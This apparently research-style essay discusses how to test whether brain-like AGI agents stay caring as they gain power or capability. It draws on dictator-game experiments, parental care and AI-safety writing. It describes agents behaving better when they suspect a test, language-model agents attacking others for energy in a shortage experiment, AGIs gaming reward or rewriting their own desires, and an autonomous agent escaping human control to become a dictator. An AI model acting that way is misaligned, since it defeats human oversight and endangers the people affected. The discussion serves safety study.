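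Of the 36 dictators who received money in the anonymous game, two-thirds left nothing, and 84% left a dollar or nothing. Two left $5 and one left $9. In an earlier $10 game, where the experimenters could see each decision, 79% of dictators had left something and 20% had left half. The economists Koch and Normann put the average gift in the anonymous version at 9.2% of the money and think the result supports Glaucon. Hoffman and her co-workers concluded that people give mainly because of what they expect others to think or do. *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, 1999) later reported similar results from anonymous games, in which more than 60% of dictators kept everything and none gave away half.

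Other researchers doubt that being observed by the experimenters makes much difference. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, tested this directly and found no evidence for it. They think differences in the written instructions explain why some studies find so much more giving than others. *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* reports in its full title that revealing donors' decisions to recipients "does not substantially impact donor behavior". Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012), in *Big experimenter is watching you!*, describe the earlier results as mixed and say that differences in method make it hard to isolate the effect of anonymity. So we know that many people keep everything when nobody can find out, but not how many of them would give something if somebody could.

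Some people give to avoid disappointing the recipient. Koch and Normann's *Giving in dictator games* describes an experiment in which 70% of dictators decided to give something. The experimenters then offered all the dictators a way out of the game that spared them the recipient's judgement. A third took it, which reduced the share who gave to 43% and the average gift from 25% to 15% of the money. A test for AGIs should offer a similar exit, because a powerful agent could often choose not to know about the people it was harming.

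The threat of punishment seems to matter more than being watched. Bolton and colleagues review an experiment in which first movers repeatedly chose between splitting $4 equally and taking a larger share, from $2.20 up to $3.80. When the other player could reject an unequal split and leave both with nothing, 30% of the later games ended with the first mover taking the larger share and the other player accepting it. Hiding the choices from the experimenters raised this to 46%. In a third version, the experimenters could see everything, but the first mover kept the money even if the other player rejected the split, and the figure was 100%.

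As in the dictator game, a first mover gained exactly as much as the other player lost, so even someone with a generous caring weight of 0.9 would take the larger share. The result therefore doesn't show that kindness collapsed completely. To find out how far caring falls when the other player is powerless, experimenters would need games in which the victim loses much more than the winner gains.

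Bolton and colleagues also found that dictators decide how much to give out of the money available in a whole session, rather than game by game. An agent that remembers a hundred small choices may likewise treat them as one large one. Testers can avoid this by restoring the agent from the same saved state before each choice.

People also use power more selfishly when they think they have earned it. Hoffman and colleagues recall experiments in which two people bargained face to face over $14. One of them, the controller, would get $12 if they could not agree. When a random draw chose the controller, all 12 pairs split the money equally, so every controller accepted $7 instead of $12. In a later version, players competed for the role and the instructions stressed that the winner had earned it. Only 4 of 22 pairs then split equally, and controllers took $12.52 on average. Similarly, in the team's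 own dictator games, dictators who won the role in a quiz gave significantly less than those who got it by chance, and almost as little as those who were anonymous.

An AGI that had built a successful company or won a war might well think that it had earned its position. Testers should therefore compare agents that win power with agents that receive it by luck. The human data can't show how either kind of agent would behave after years in charge. The dictator-game experiments mostly involved students dividing about ten dollars, and no participant ruled over anyone. About a third of the anonymous dictators still gave something away, and a designer would most like to understand the drives of these people. But one gift of a dollar or two is weak evidence that a person would stay caring if they held real power.

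### Parents and infants

Parental care is the most familiar case of the strong serving the weak. A baby cannot repay its parents or punish them, and for years it cannot tell anyone how they treat it. Yet most parents give up sleep, money and time for it. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed that AI developers try to give their systems something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

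*What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI* makes a similar point from a father's experience. When his interests collide with his children's, he says, he would decide in their favour in most cases, even if that hurt him more than the opposite decision would hurt them. That corresponds to a caring weight above 1. He thinks evolution has solved the alignment problem in this special case, but not in a fail-safe way, since countless parents neglect or abuse their children.

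This care evolved for a reason that does not apply to machines. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when r × B > C, where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains and r is how closely they are related. Between parent and child, r is one half. The rule has the same form as the test for the caring weight, but it concerns numbers of offspring rather than feelings. An AGI would share no genes with us, so its designers would have to specify the care that natural selection gave parents.

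Byrnes sees no use for the brain's love circuits in AGI alignment and thinks companionate love works on much the same principles as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. But a parent's attachment may add something useful, since it is directed at particular individuals and lasts through years of tantrums.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Good parents often overrule their children, and we accept this because children know less and will one day grow up. Humans under a maternal AGI would never grow up in the relevant sense, so it might always know better and have a reason to overrule them. Parents also favour their own children over other people's, sometimes ferociously, so an AGI that was maternal towards its owner's family could be dangerous to their neighbours.

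Parental care is good evidence that innate drives can produce concern for someone who is helpless. It is weaker evidence that this concern lasts without supervision, because relatives, neighbours and courts watch over parents. Testers of a social-instinct specification could check this by leaving one agent in sole, unsupervised charge of a helpless agent that is not its offspring.

### Varying power in a test

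A tester can give an agent power in three ways: by lowering the chance that anyone discovers the harm, by removing the agent's need for the other's cooperation, and by widening the gap in resources between them. The first two change the weight that testers measure even if the agent's feelings stay the same. Roughly,

measured weight = w + (q × F + k × R) / L

w is how much the agent really cares, and L is the other's loss. q is the chance of discovery, F is the fine, k is the chance that the harm ends a useful partnership, and R is what the partnership is worth. With invented numbers, suppose the loss is 10 units, a fine of 8 has a 25% chance of being imposed, and a partnership worth 10 has a 20% chance of ending. Fear of the fine and fear of losing the partner then each add 0.2 to the measured weight. The table shows three agents facing these risks.

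| Condition | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others may find out, and the agent needs its partner | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nobody can find out | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The agent does not need its partner | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Nobody can find out, and the agent does not need its partner | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Agent A's true weight is 0.05 and B's is 0.5. C cares as much as B until it is completely free to do harm, when its true weight drops to 0.05. Testers should compare each agent's weight with the floor when every outside reason for kindness is gone. If the floor is 0.1, B passes and A and C fail. Requiring that the measured weight never fall would reject B, whose measured weight falls when fines and partners are removed even though its concern for others never changes. Removing one restraint at a time would never distinguish B from C, because C's concern drops only when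 no restraints remain.

A small gift from a rich agent is also weak evidence that it cares. Suppose an agent's welfare depends on the logarithm of how much food it has, so that losing half its food is equally bad whether it is rich or poor. A rich agent has 1,000 units, a poor one has 10, and the poor one is about to lose 5. If the rich agent gives up 5 units to prevent this, its caring weight may be as low as 0.007. To check that the weight is at least 0.1, testers would have to see whether it would give up 67 units to save the other's 5. A test that used the same size of gift as agents got richer would make them seem kinder the more power they had.

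The victim's distance from the agent matters too. Byrnes explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are interacting and paying attention to each other. Someone who governs a million people rarely interacts that way with any one of them, so some of the victims in a test should be strangers whom the agent knows only as entries in a ledger. The test should also let agents hold power for long periods and measure them repeatedly, because the pessimist expects them to change slowly.

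In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell proposes a final test for simulated agents. They grow up in a world with magic in place of advanced technology and compete until one of them acquires supreme power. The winner must then either bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, at the cost of its own life, or rule forever at their expense. Cannell would also run several such worlds, take the losers out and ask them which winner's world they would like to live in. Their answers would measure the winner's effect on others without relying only on human judges.

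The final choice is less demanding than it sounds, because an agent that otherwise values every life equally will die to save 100 others if its caring weight is at least 0.01. Testers checking for a minimum weight of 0.1 should put no more than ten other lives at stake. The prospect of ruling forever makes the sacrifice harder, but testers would not know by how much. Each world also produces only one winner and one choice, so by the earlier rule for clean records, testers would need about 300 worlds in which every winner chose the others before they could claim a failure rate below 1%.

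Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's motives need not resemble human ones. They need only produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it an opportunity to go rogue. On this view, an AGI need not be caring in all these conditions. One that was stingy in dictator games could still be acceptable if it reliably refused to seize power. Testers could then concentrate on fewer conditions, though these would be the hardest to simulate. Carlsmith admits that some worries remain, including that an AI might find a harmful plan that its principles happen not to forbid.

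### Language-model agents in a shortage

Without such tests, experiments with language models give only indirect evidence of how much behaviour can change when resources run out. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents built on eight models into a simple grid world. Every step used energy, and an agent that ran out died. The agents could move, share energy, reproduce, or attack another agent, killing it and taking its energy. The researchers did not tell them to survive.

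One experiment put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Staying still used 1 unit a step, so neither agent could last more than 20 steps without taking the other's energy. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and never shared. Two of Google's Gemini models attacked in half of the trials. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83% of trials. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, neither attacked nor shared.

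GPT-4o's record is the most relevant to the robustness standard. In a larger simulation, with up to 60 agents and regular supplies of food, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked only occasionally. A tester who saw only that simulation might have called them generous, and would have been wrong about what they did when attacking was the only way to get more energy.

But the two agents started equal, so this tested scarcity rather than power. To test power more directly, testers could make a small change by giving one agent 200 units and the other 20, and letting only the richer one attack. If it killed the poorer one, it would do so for a modest gain and not to survive the next few steps. Testers could then vary the gain to estimate a caring weight.

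The experiment also seems to have run only six trials for each condition, since all the percentages are multiples of one-sixth. A model that never attacked in six trials could still have a true attack rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. And language models are poor evidence about innate drives, as noted earlier. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent can be kind when resources are plentiful and violent when they are scarce.

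### When an agent suspects a test

Masumori and Ikegami also repeated the two-agent experiment with instructions that described the situation as a game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of the trials. With six trials per condition, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it is only suggestive. But a tester can't ignore the possibility that an agent behaves differently depending on what it thinks is happening.

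An agent that wants power and believes someone is watching will behave well until the test is over. The danger grows with intelligence, because a more intelligent agent is better at noticing that a situation is too convenient or that its victims are too simple. An agent that suspects a test may also be kinder than usual for innocent reasons, as people are in front of guests. In both cases, the measured weight is too high.

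Cannell's remedy is to keep agents ignorant of computers so that they could not form the suspicion. They would live their whole lives in a low-technology simulation that exchanged almost no information with the outside. Cannell thinks this would also keep them safe, because what a mind achieves depends heavily on the knowledge available to it. A genius raised in a village around 400 BCE, he says, would at best become a Plato, but more likely a farmer. He also thinks an agent raised in a cartoon world would have no more reason to believe in our world than we have to believe in one with four dimensions of space.

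Cannell is more worried about religion. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to be kind, and testers could not tell how it would behave without that belief. Such an agent in effect believes it is being tested, and in a simulation it would be right. Human societies have repeatedly invented such gods, though Cannell takes some comfort from Confucianism and some Greek philosophy. He would prefer worlds without divine judgement. Failing that, he would design religions whose gods reward something unrelated to kindness, such as dying in a thunderstorm, which earned entry to one Aztec paradise.

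Cannell also expects judges to be able to read an agent's inner monologue and search its memories, so they could check for selfish plans and for suspicions that it is being tested. But he thinks inspecting an agent's mind at every important decision may take too many resources, which is one reason he puts so much effort into designing the world.

The agents' ignorance makes the test valid, but it also limits what the test can cover. An agent in a village with magic can gain power over other villagers, but it can't copy itself, rewrite its own code or persuade a billion people at once. Cannell suggests spells that stand in for doomsday weapons and for copying minds into computers, which could imitate some of this. But the agents would meet only the kinds of power that the designers had thought of in advance.

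An AGI in use would also have to know about computers, and would probably learn that people test AIs in simulations. It might then wonder whether its own world was another test, and behave well in case it was. This would help only with agents that had passed their tests without really caring, and only until they became convinced that nobody was watching.

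## Staying caring as the agent becomes more capable

An agent can become more capable without gaining power. Suppose two simulated villagers have the same house, the same neighbours and the same risk of punishment for theft, but one learns ten times as fast. It soon knows which plants are poisonous, who distrusts whom and how far a rumour will travel. If it uses this knowledge to escape punishment, the power tests described above apply. But greater ability could also change what the villager wants, even if its neighbours remain just as able to punish it. It forms concepts it lacked when it learned to care, finds strategies its designers never considered, and may learn to change itself.

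### How learning can undo care

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of learning that happen continually in a brain and would also happen in a brain-like AGI. One updates the agent's beliefs about the world. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala knows something new but wants the same things as before. The other updates the agent's desires based on reward. Someone who tries a new hobby and enjoys it wants to do it again, while a depressed person may stop enjoying an old pastime and lose the desire to do it.

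Growing capability could undermine the agent's care in two ways. As its desires fit the reward function more closely, they also fit the function's mistakes, so the agent comes to want whatever the programmers rewarded by accident. And as its picture of the world changes, the concepts that its desires refer to may change with it.

The agent might also change its desires on purpose. People already take medicines to reduce their appetite or improve their attention because they dislike the drives they were born with. An agent that found sympathy painful might want to weaken it, and it could edit its own code far more easily than a person can operate on her own brain.

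Byrnes expects most agents to resist changes to their desires. A man who has spent years on nuclear disarmament would turn down a meditation course that made him content with the world as it is, because his work would suffer. An agent can also protect its desires by avoiding certain experiences, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he never gets addicted. Bad desires can be protected in the same ways, so an agent that gained control of its own learning while it was still callous might stay callous permanently.

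To check whether an agent would give up some of its concern for others to become more capable, testers could offer it a potion that makes it a better trader but halves its distress at other people's pain. An agent that cares about its neighbours has a reason to refuse, because its future self would help them less.

### Updating the sense of good, or stopping

The visceral reaction updating dilemma came up earlier as an obstacle to staying honest in power, but it applies to any agent that keeps learning. Suppose an AGI cares for hospital patients, and its reward function uses a detector that infers happiness from their faces. At first, the agent learns to relieve pain and keep patients company, because this makes them smile. Later, it may discover a cosmetic injection that fixes the face in a smile, which the detector registers as bliss. If the agent's desires are still updating, it may come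 to want everyone to have the injection. Byrnes gives harsher examples, such as an AGI that depends on human feedback and kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good marks.

If the programmers switch off this kind of learning while the agent still wants to relieve pain and keep people company, it will never come to want the injection for its own sake. But suppose medicine later advances enough to cure a patient's depression by replacing much of her personality. The agent learned its feelings about helping before this was possible, so it can't tell from them whether the treatment would help her or destroy her.

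Byrnes describes a milder case of the same problem, an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom someone could talk out of his faith. Doing so would fit some of what we mean by helpfulness and conflict with the rest. A person would think about it from several angles, notice how each one felt, and gradually reach a view. An AGI whose feelings had stopped updating might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concepts with new ones that carried no feeling, and become indifferent.

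Byrnes thinks we underestimate this danger because "human flourishing" is largely another way of saying "good". When we ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, we consult our own innate reactions without noticing, so the term seems to apply sensibly to every new case. An AGI that merely had the concept marked as desirable would have no such reactions. This is an argument for the social-instinct route, because an agent with working human-like drives would have them. But it would then be updating its desires from those drives again, and could learn to game them.

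People seem to avoid both problems to some extent by updating selectively. On Byrnes's account, the part of the brain that learns to recognise other people updates only when the senses detect an actual person. It still responds to thoughts about absent people, but doesn't unlearn anything from them. The same mechanism can preserve mistakes. Someone terrified of spiders may see thousands of harmless ones and stay terrified, because each fearful reaction reinforces the fear.

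In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he finds both sides of the dilemma unacceptable. He used to keep rejecting one plan because of one side and then its replacement because of the other, until it seemed that no solution could exist. He has since dropped that conclusion, because people would face the same dilemma without AGI. An AGI that only advised people could postpone some of the trouble, because it could work on the problem before anyone deployed radically new technology.

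### Locking values in, or leaving them open

In Byrnes's value drift dilemma, designers must choose between permanently fixing a conviction such as "torture is bad" and leaving it open to revision. A commenter on *Perils* points out that until the 18th century almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. If someone had built an AGI in 1700 and fixed its values, it might still be defending slavery today. Even "torture is bad" could become hard to apply. If people could copy, pause and rerun a mind, an agent could not tell from the fixed rule alone whether replaying a painful memory a thousand times was torture.

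If the designers leave the agent's values open to change, they can't rely on the agent's own opinion of the values it ends up with. Byrnes observes that young radicals tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative, yet older people usually think their views have improved with age. A cynic would say older people judge the change by their new standards. An AGI that had slowly stopped caring about people could likewise describe the change as growing up.

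Byrnes suggests that designers could install drives they approve of and accept whatever the AGI comes to want after learning and reflection, an approach he half-jokingly calls a "cop-out". Most parents are similarly happy to hand the future to the next generation without knowing what it will choose. The comparison with parents is imperfect, because our grandchildren will have nearly the same drives as we do and will grow up among people who knew us.

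Testers can partly solve this problem by fixing how they measure the caring weight while letting the agent's opinions change. An agent could revise its views on religion, art or government and still pass, as long as its caring weight towards people stayed above the minimum. But the testers must also fix whose losses count, or an agent could pass by counting fewer beings as people.

### How a goal could wear down scruples

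Some of an agent's desires are about results, and others are about how it behaves. Byrnes's pessimist worries that an agent set on universal pleasure would slowly shift social norms. He is predicting that its desires about results would eventually outweigh its desires about behavior. AI safety researchers call a similar problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If programmers forbid one harmful plan, the agent looks for the most similar plan that they didn't forbid.

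Small steps can add up to a large change. Suppose an agent wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible, but never offers a drug more than 2% stronger than what they are used to. People get used to each new strength, so after 35 steps the usual dose has doubled, and after 350 it is about a thousand times the original. The agent never broke its rule, and nobody objected to any particular step.

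The optimist replies that an agent that cared about respecting people could compare each dose with the one they started from. If it refused to go more than 20% beyond that starting dose, it would stop after nine steps.

The pessimist accuses the optimist of being inconsistent. Scruples were supposed to make the agent safe because they were not about results, but now the agent must use them to judge where society will be in a thousand steps. The optimist answers that Approval Reward produces both desires about results and desires that are not about results. An agent could see its life as a story in which it wants to have been a good influence, and so care about its kindness today and its effect on the future for the same reason. The pessimist objects that the two will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the agent will give the future enough weight. The optimist concedes this but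 says a plan that might work is better than no plan.

Testers can look for this kind of drift if the test lasts long enough. They could save copies of the simulated villagers on the first day, let an agent live among the originals for many years, and then show the copies what the village has become. They could also run the same village without the agent to see how much its customs would have changed anyway. The copies' reactions would need careful interpretation, since a villager who had always kept slaves might be appalled by a village that had freed them.

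### The real world keeps training the agent

A developer could not avoid these problems by switching off all learning once an agent passed its tests. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes points out that an AI could not run a company unless it kept working out new things in unpredictable areas. Such an agent will change somewhat every month, and its dealings with customers, rivals and flatterers will train it in ways that no test plan controls.

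How greater capability affects the agent's caring depends on what the reward function responds to. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being called Omega, who offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will fall into the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect us, and 100,000 people will never catch HIV. He presses it. Each day the offer gets worse, until Omega proposes to vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's wife. He refuses, although nobody would ever know.

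Byrnes compares this with an AGI whose reward depends only on what others can observe. When it breaks a small rule unnoticed and gains something, it learns that breaking rules unnoticed is worthwhile, and it goes on to learn the same about larger and larger rules. Byrnes doesn't learn this lesson himself because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant to him, even though he will never see them. At first he attributed much of this to the brain pausing certain updates. He has since said that pausing alone leads to phobias and caution, and that the important part is a reward function that responds to the belief that others are happy.

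A short test could miss the difference between these agents. Suppose an agent's caring weight moves from its starting value, w₀, towards a long-run value, w∞, that its drives support:

w(t) = w∞ + (w₀ − w∞) × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the test began, and τ sets how slowly the weight changes. In an invented example, two agents both start at a weight of 0.5, and τ is 50 years. The first has drives that support a weight of 0.3, while the second has nothing to sustain its concern, so its weight decays toward zero. After ten years their weights are 0.46 and 0.41, a difference testers could easily mistake for noise. After 200 years they are 0.30 and 0.01. At the thousandfold speed that Byrnes uses as an illustration, an AGI would live through 200 years in about ten weeks.

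Testers could keep testing after release by regularly copying the agent and putting the copy through the power tests. If the agent runs about a thousand times faster than a human, a check-up once per year of the agent's time would be needed about every nine hours. The copies might also suspect that they are being tested.

### Whether intelligence makes people kinder

Byrnes doesn't see an obvious connection between intelligence and kindness in people. His examples are Emmy Noether, a great mathematician who by his account was a thoroughly good person, and William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor whom he despises. If intelligence did make people kinder, designers might have less reason to worry that an agent would stop caring as it became more capable.

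The largest study of the question suggests that more intelligent people tend to behave more prosocially. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) used Swedish records on 1.2 million people, almost all men who had taken an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service. People who scored one standard deviation higher, about 15 IQ points, were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own an environmentally friendly car.

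Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) describes intelligence as having a "direct and profound impact" on these behaviors, but intelligent people also tend to have had different childhoods, so the economists compared twins. In an earlier version of the study, Elinder and Erixson (2023) found that the link fell to 26% for charity, 11% for voting and 13% for cars. Petrova's *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (2026) reports that, in the published version, background explains about half of the original association and the result for cars is no longer statistically significant among twins. Income explained little of the link, though education explained some.

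These records provide little evidence of a floor. A man counted as a donor if he had given a single charity 200 kronor, about $20, in a four-year period, and someone could do that and still be ruthless in business. The trend also can't continue indefinitely. Turnout in the election studied was 45.5%, so a 31% increase per standard deviation is about 14 percentage points. If that trend continued, turnout would reach about 102% at four standard deviations above the average.

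Results from laboratory games are less encouraging. Elinder and Erixson list four earlier experiments on giving or contributing to a common pot in which cleverer people were less generous, three in which they were more generous and two that found no link. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis of repeated versions of this game at several American colleges, which found that students cooperated 5–8% more for every extra 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT, an entrance exam.

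Clever players may cooperate in these games because it benefits them. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes an experiment in which groups of more intelligent players started out no more cooperative than other groups but learned to return each other's cooperation. This difference disappeared when the game was less likely to continue. Another experiment linked purely self-interested choices to higher IQ, and the researchers suspected that such players were selfish only when they expected no consequences. As an agent like that gets cleverer, it becomes better at both cooperating and noticing when it no longer needs to.

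Reasoning may affect the form of kindness more than the amount. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, reasoning ability and empathy both tended to go with helping people fairly and effectively. Their link with self-reported ordinary good deeds was often weaker and sometimes negative. All of this evidence concerns people with human drives and brains, so it can't show what happens to an agent with ten times as many neurons. Trends in the values of present language models would be indirect evidence too.

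### A ladder of larger agents

Testers could look for the effect directly by training the same specification at increasing levels of capability. They would keep every drive at the same setting and raise agents of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times some small starting size. They would put the agents of each size through the hardest power test and plot their caring weights. They would then repeat the process with agents that learn faster and with agents that live longer.

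The table shows invented results for two specifications, again assuming bell curves and a floor of 0.1.

| Relative size | D: mean (spread) | D: below the floor | E: mean (spread) | E: below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.003% | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.48 (0.10) | 0.007% | 0.50 (0.13) | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.46 (0.10) | 0.02% | 0.50 (0.17) | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.44 (0.10) | 0.03% | 0.50 (0.22) | 3.5% |

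Testers should plot the lower tail as well as the mean. E's mean stays the same as its agents grow, but the agents become less alike, and at the largest size about one in 29 falls below the floor. A graph of the means alone would hide this and make D look worse than E, because D's mean keeps falling.

D's mean falls by 0.02 for every tenfold increase in size, so if the trend stayed linear, it would reach the floor after another 17 tenfold increases. With 100 agents at each size, the statistical error in the slope is small, and even the steepest plausible slope would take about 12. The weak point of this extrapolation is the assumption that the trend stays linear.

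If training cost is proportional to size and testers raise equal numbers at each size, the largest agents in such a ladder take up 90% of the budget, so testers will be tempted to train only a few of them. If they train three and all three pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Testing every combination of four sizes, four learning speeds and four lifetimes would require 64 kinds of agent, or 19,200 agents at 300 of each kind. Varying one feature at a time would require only ten kinds, but would miss an agent that became callous only when it was both large and old.

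Size is also a poor measure of ability. A commenter on Byrnes's sharp left turn post cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed to train a language model rises as the 20th power of its accuracy, so a thousandfold increase in computing power would improve accuracy by only about 41%. Brain-like AGI might be different, but testers should plot the caring weight against what the agents can do, such as their scores on unfamiliar puzzles.

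### Why the trend might break

Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that AI systems will at some point start to work well far outside the conditions of their training, as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He predicts that their good behaviour will not carry over, and he calls this the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection shaped our ancestors to pass on their genes, and for a long time hunger and sexual desire were enough to make them do so. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without passing on their genes.

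Yudkowsky explains why ability might carry over better than good motives. When an agent has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and it corrects the belief. But if the agent has a bad goal and behaved acceptably in training, nothing in the world shows it that the goal is bad.

Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor analogy for programming, so he instead tells a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a taste for sugar and an interest in exploring, and tests them in the Africa of the time, where they do well. When she comes back today, she finds ice cream and people who explore imaginary worlds without leaving the sofa. The drives still work, but people have invented things that satisfy them more directly than anything in her tests. Byrnes suspects that our social instincts have survived partly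 because technology has not been good at exploiting them, and he worries about what virtual friends will do.

Critics disagree about whether Ev should be disappointed. In Byrnes's summary, Cannell and the writer Katja Grace reply that humans have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day fill the universe. Byrnes says we can't settle whether Ev would be pleased, because many different aims would have led her to the same design. He is confident only that she would be surprised. Quintin Pope, another critic of Soares, thinks evolution differs too much from AI training to support the prediction. He also argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals by passing on ideas efficiently, and that language models already do this. Byrnes replies that progress also requires judging which ideas are good and building on them.

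Millidge, who thinks empathy comes naturally from how brains learn, argues that good motives will carry over better than ability because it is usually easier to know what we want than how to get it. Most people couldn't make a super-plague but know they oppose one, so an AI could likewise learn our preferences about things far beyond its own skills. Byrnes accepts that an AI could know what we want, but doubts that it would keep wanting to act accordingly as its ideas and options changed.

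Millidge would expect the caring weight to stay level all the way up a ladder of increasingly capable agents. Soares would expect it to stay level only until the agents began to work well far outside their training. If the ladder stopped before that point, a level caring weight would fit both predictions.

The commenter who cited Ord thinks progress will be gradual, so methods that work on one model will probably work on one that is only 10% more capable. Byrnes agrees that the turn may not happen overnight, but he notes that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years while their brains hardly changed. A ladder that varied only size would have missed that change, so it should include societies in which agents keep the same brains for many generations and build on one another's discoveries.

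Byrnes thinks watching language models can't settle the argument, because they don't accumulate discoveries of their own in this way. He made that judgement when OpenAI's o1 was new, so it may be out of date.

### What a sandbox cannot show

Byrnes doubts tests in a closed simulation, or sandbox, partly because he can predict so little about people. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can look into his own mind, yet he has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. Testers would know even less about a new kind of agent. Ev's trials in Africa had the same limit, since they couldn't show what people would do once they had invented ice cream.

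A simulation also has limited computing power, which restricts what an agent inside it can become. An agent that would take over a city if it had the resources might look modest in a village where it never had enough.

Byrnes rates supervising an AGI during use more highly than testing it beforehand. Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas people could make spot checks and inspect an AGI's trained model while it worked. But if a person has to approve every step, the AGI can only work at human speed, and Byrnes expects people to build systems that work without that approval.

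An explanation of why the agents care would help testers predict cases the sandbox doesn't cover. Suppose they believe that Sympathy Reward supports a long-run weight of 0.3 whatever the agent's size. Before they train any agent of size 1,000, they can write down the weight they expect and how it should change if they halve the drive's strength. Several correct predictions would give them more reason to trust the next one than a smooth curve would. If a result is far from the prediction, something they don't understand has begun to affect the agents, and they should find out what before they train a larger one.

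## Why proponents demand different standards

Byrnes and most of the people who argue with him have not said which of the three standards a specification should meet. We usually have to infer their standards from their stated views on what an AGI would be for, how many AGIs there would be, how much time developers would have, and how much a good upbringing can achieve.

### What the AGI is for

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that a research team already has a working brain-like AGI that lies and cheats whenever that earns it reward. The team asks him what code to write instead. In this scenario, attempts to halt AI development have already failed, and other teams will probably have the same technology within two years, perhaps within months. Unless someone prevents it, one of these teams will eventually build a ruthless superintelligence that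 could wipe out humanity. Byrnes therefore judges each possible job for the first team's AGI partly by whether it would help prevent this.

Byrnes tentatively favours an AGI adviser that could read every book and website but not change them, and that would think perhaps a hundred times faster than a person. It would work out what people could do about dangerous AI and discuss the options with them. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but every other plan he can think of seems worse. The adviser might be wrong or stumped, or might have to do dangerous research itself to understand the threat. People might also ignore it. Byrnes believes that stopping a rogue superintelligence would take drastic and unwelcome action, and he doubts that people would believe an AGI that told them so. A record of accurate forecasts would make it more credible. Great persuasive skill would also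 help, but it would work just as well for bad advice.

An adviser needs honesty more than unusual kindness, because one that cared deeply about people could still mislead them. Suppose one plan would save 100 lives but has only a 10% chance of being popular enough to go ahead, while a weaker plan would save 30 and has an 80% chance. An adviser that cared only about lives would falsely claim that the second plan was the best available, because it would expect to save 24 lives that way and only 10 by recommending the first. An honest adviser would describe both plans and admit that the first was better. Testers would therefore want an adviser to be more truthful than people are, which fits Byrnes's hope of giving an AGI a superhuman temperament for seeking the truth. They would also want that truthfulness to be robust, since being able to persuade anyone of anything is a form of power. It might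 be enough for the adviser to give caring about people the same weight an ordinary human does.

A system that solved one bounded problem and otherwise left the world alone would need the least kindness. Testers would mainly check that it stayed within its task, and a minimum caring weight would be a safeguard in case it did not. But Byrnes can't think of a bounded problem whose solution would stop all the other teams. One candidate is whole brain emulation. Without a way to scan brains, the AGI would have to invent something like injectable nanobots that could map trillions of synapses and send the results out of the skull, within a couple of years at most. Another is to have the AGI design a safer kind of AI. Nobody has a list of well-defined maths problems whose answers would together produce such a design, so the AGI would need broad judgement about what to work on, and Byrnes thinks it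 would end up doing the adviser's job.

An autonomous agent would study the situation as the adviser would, then act on its own conclusions. Byrnes is fairly confident that a competent one could prevent rogue superintelligence anywhere on Earth. He also expects that it would escape human control and make itself a global dictator, ideally a benevolent one that later gave up power. Because it could build whatever future it wanted, its idea of goodness would have to be much more accurate than an adviser's. The robustness standard fits this role best, since the agent would always operate under the conditions that this standard tests. Many people would also want the agent to be kinder than a typical human, and Byrnes says he would find it terrifying to be benevolent dictator of the universe.

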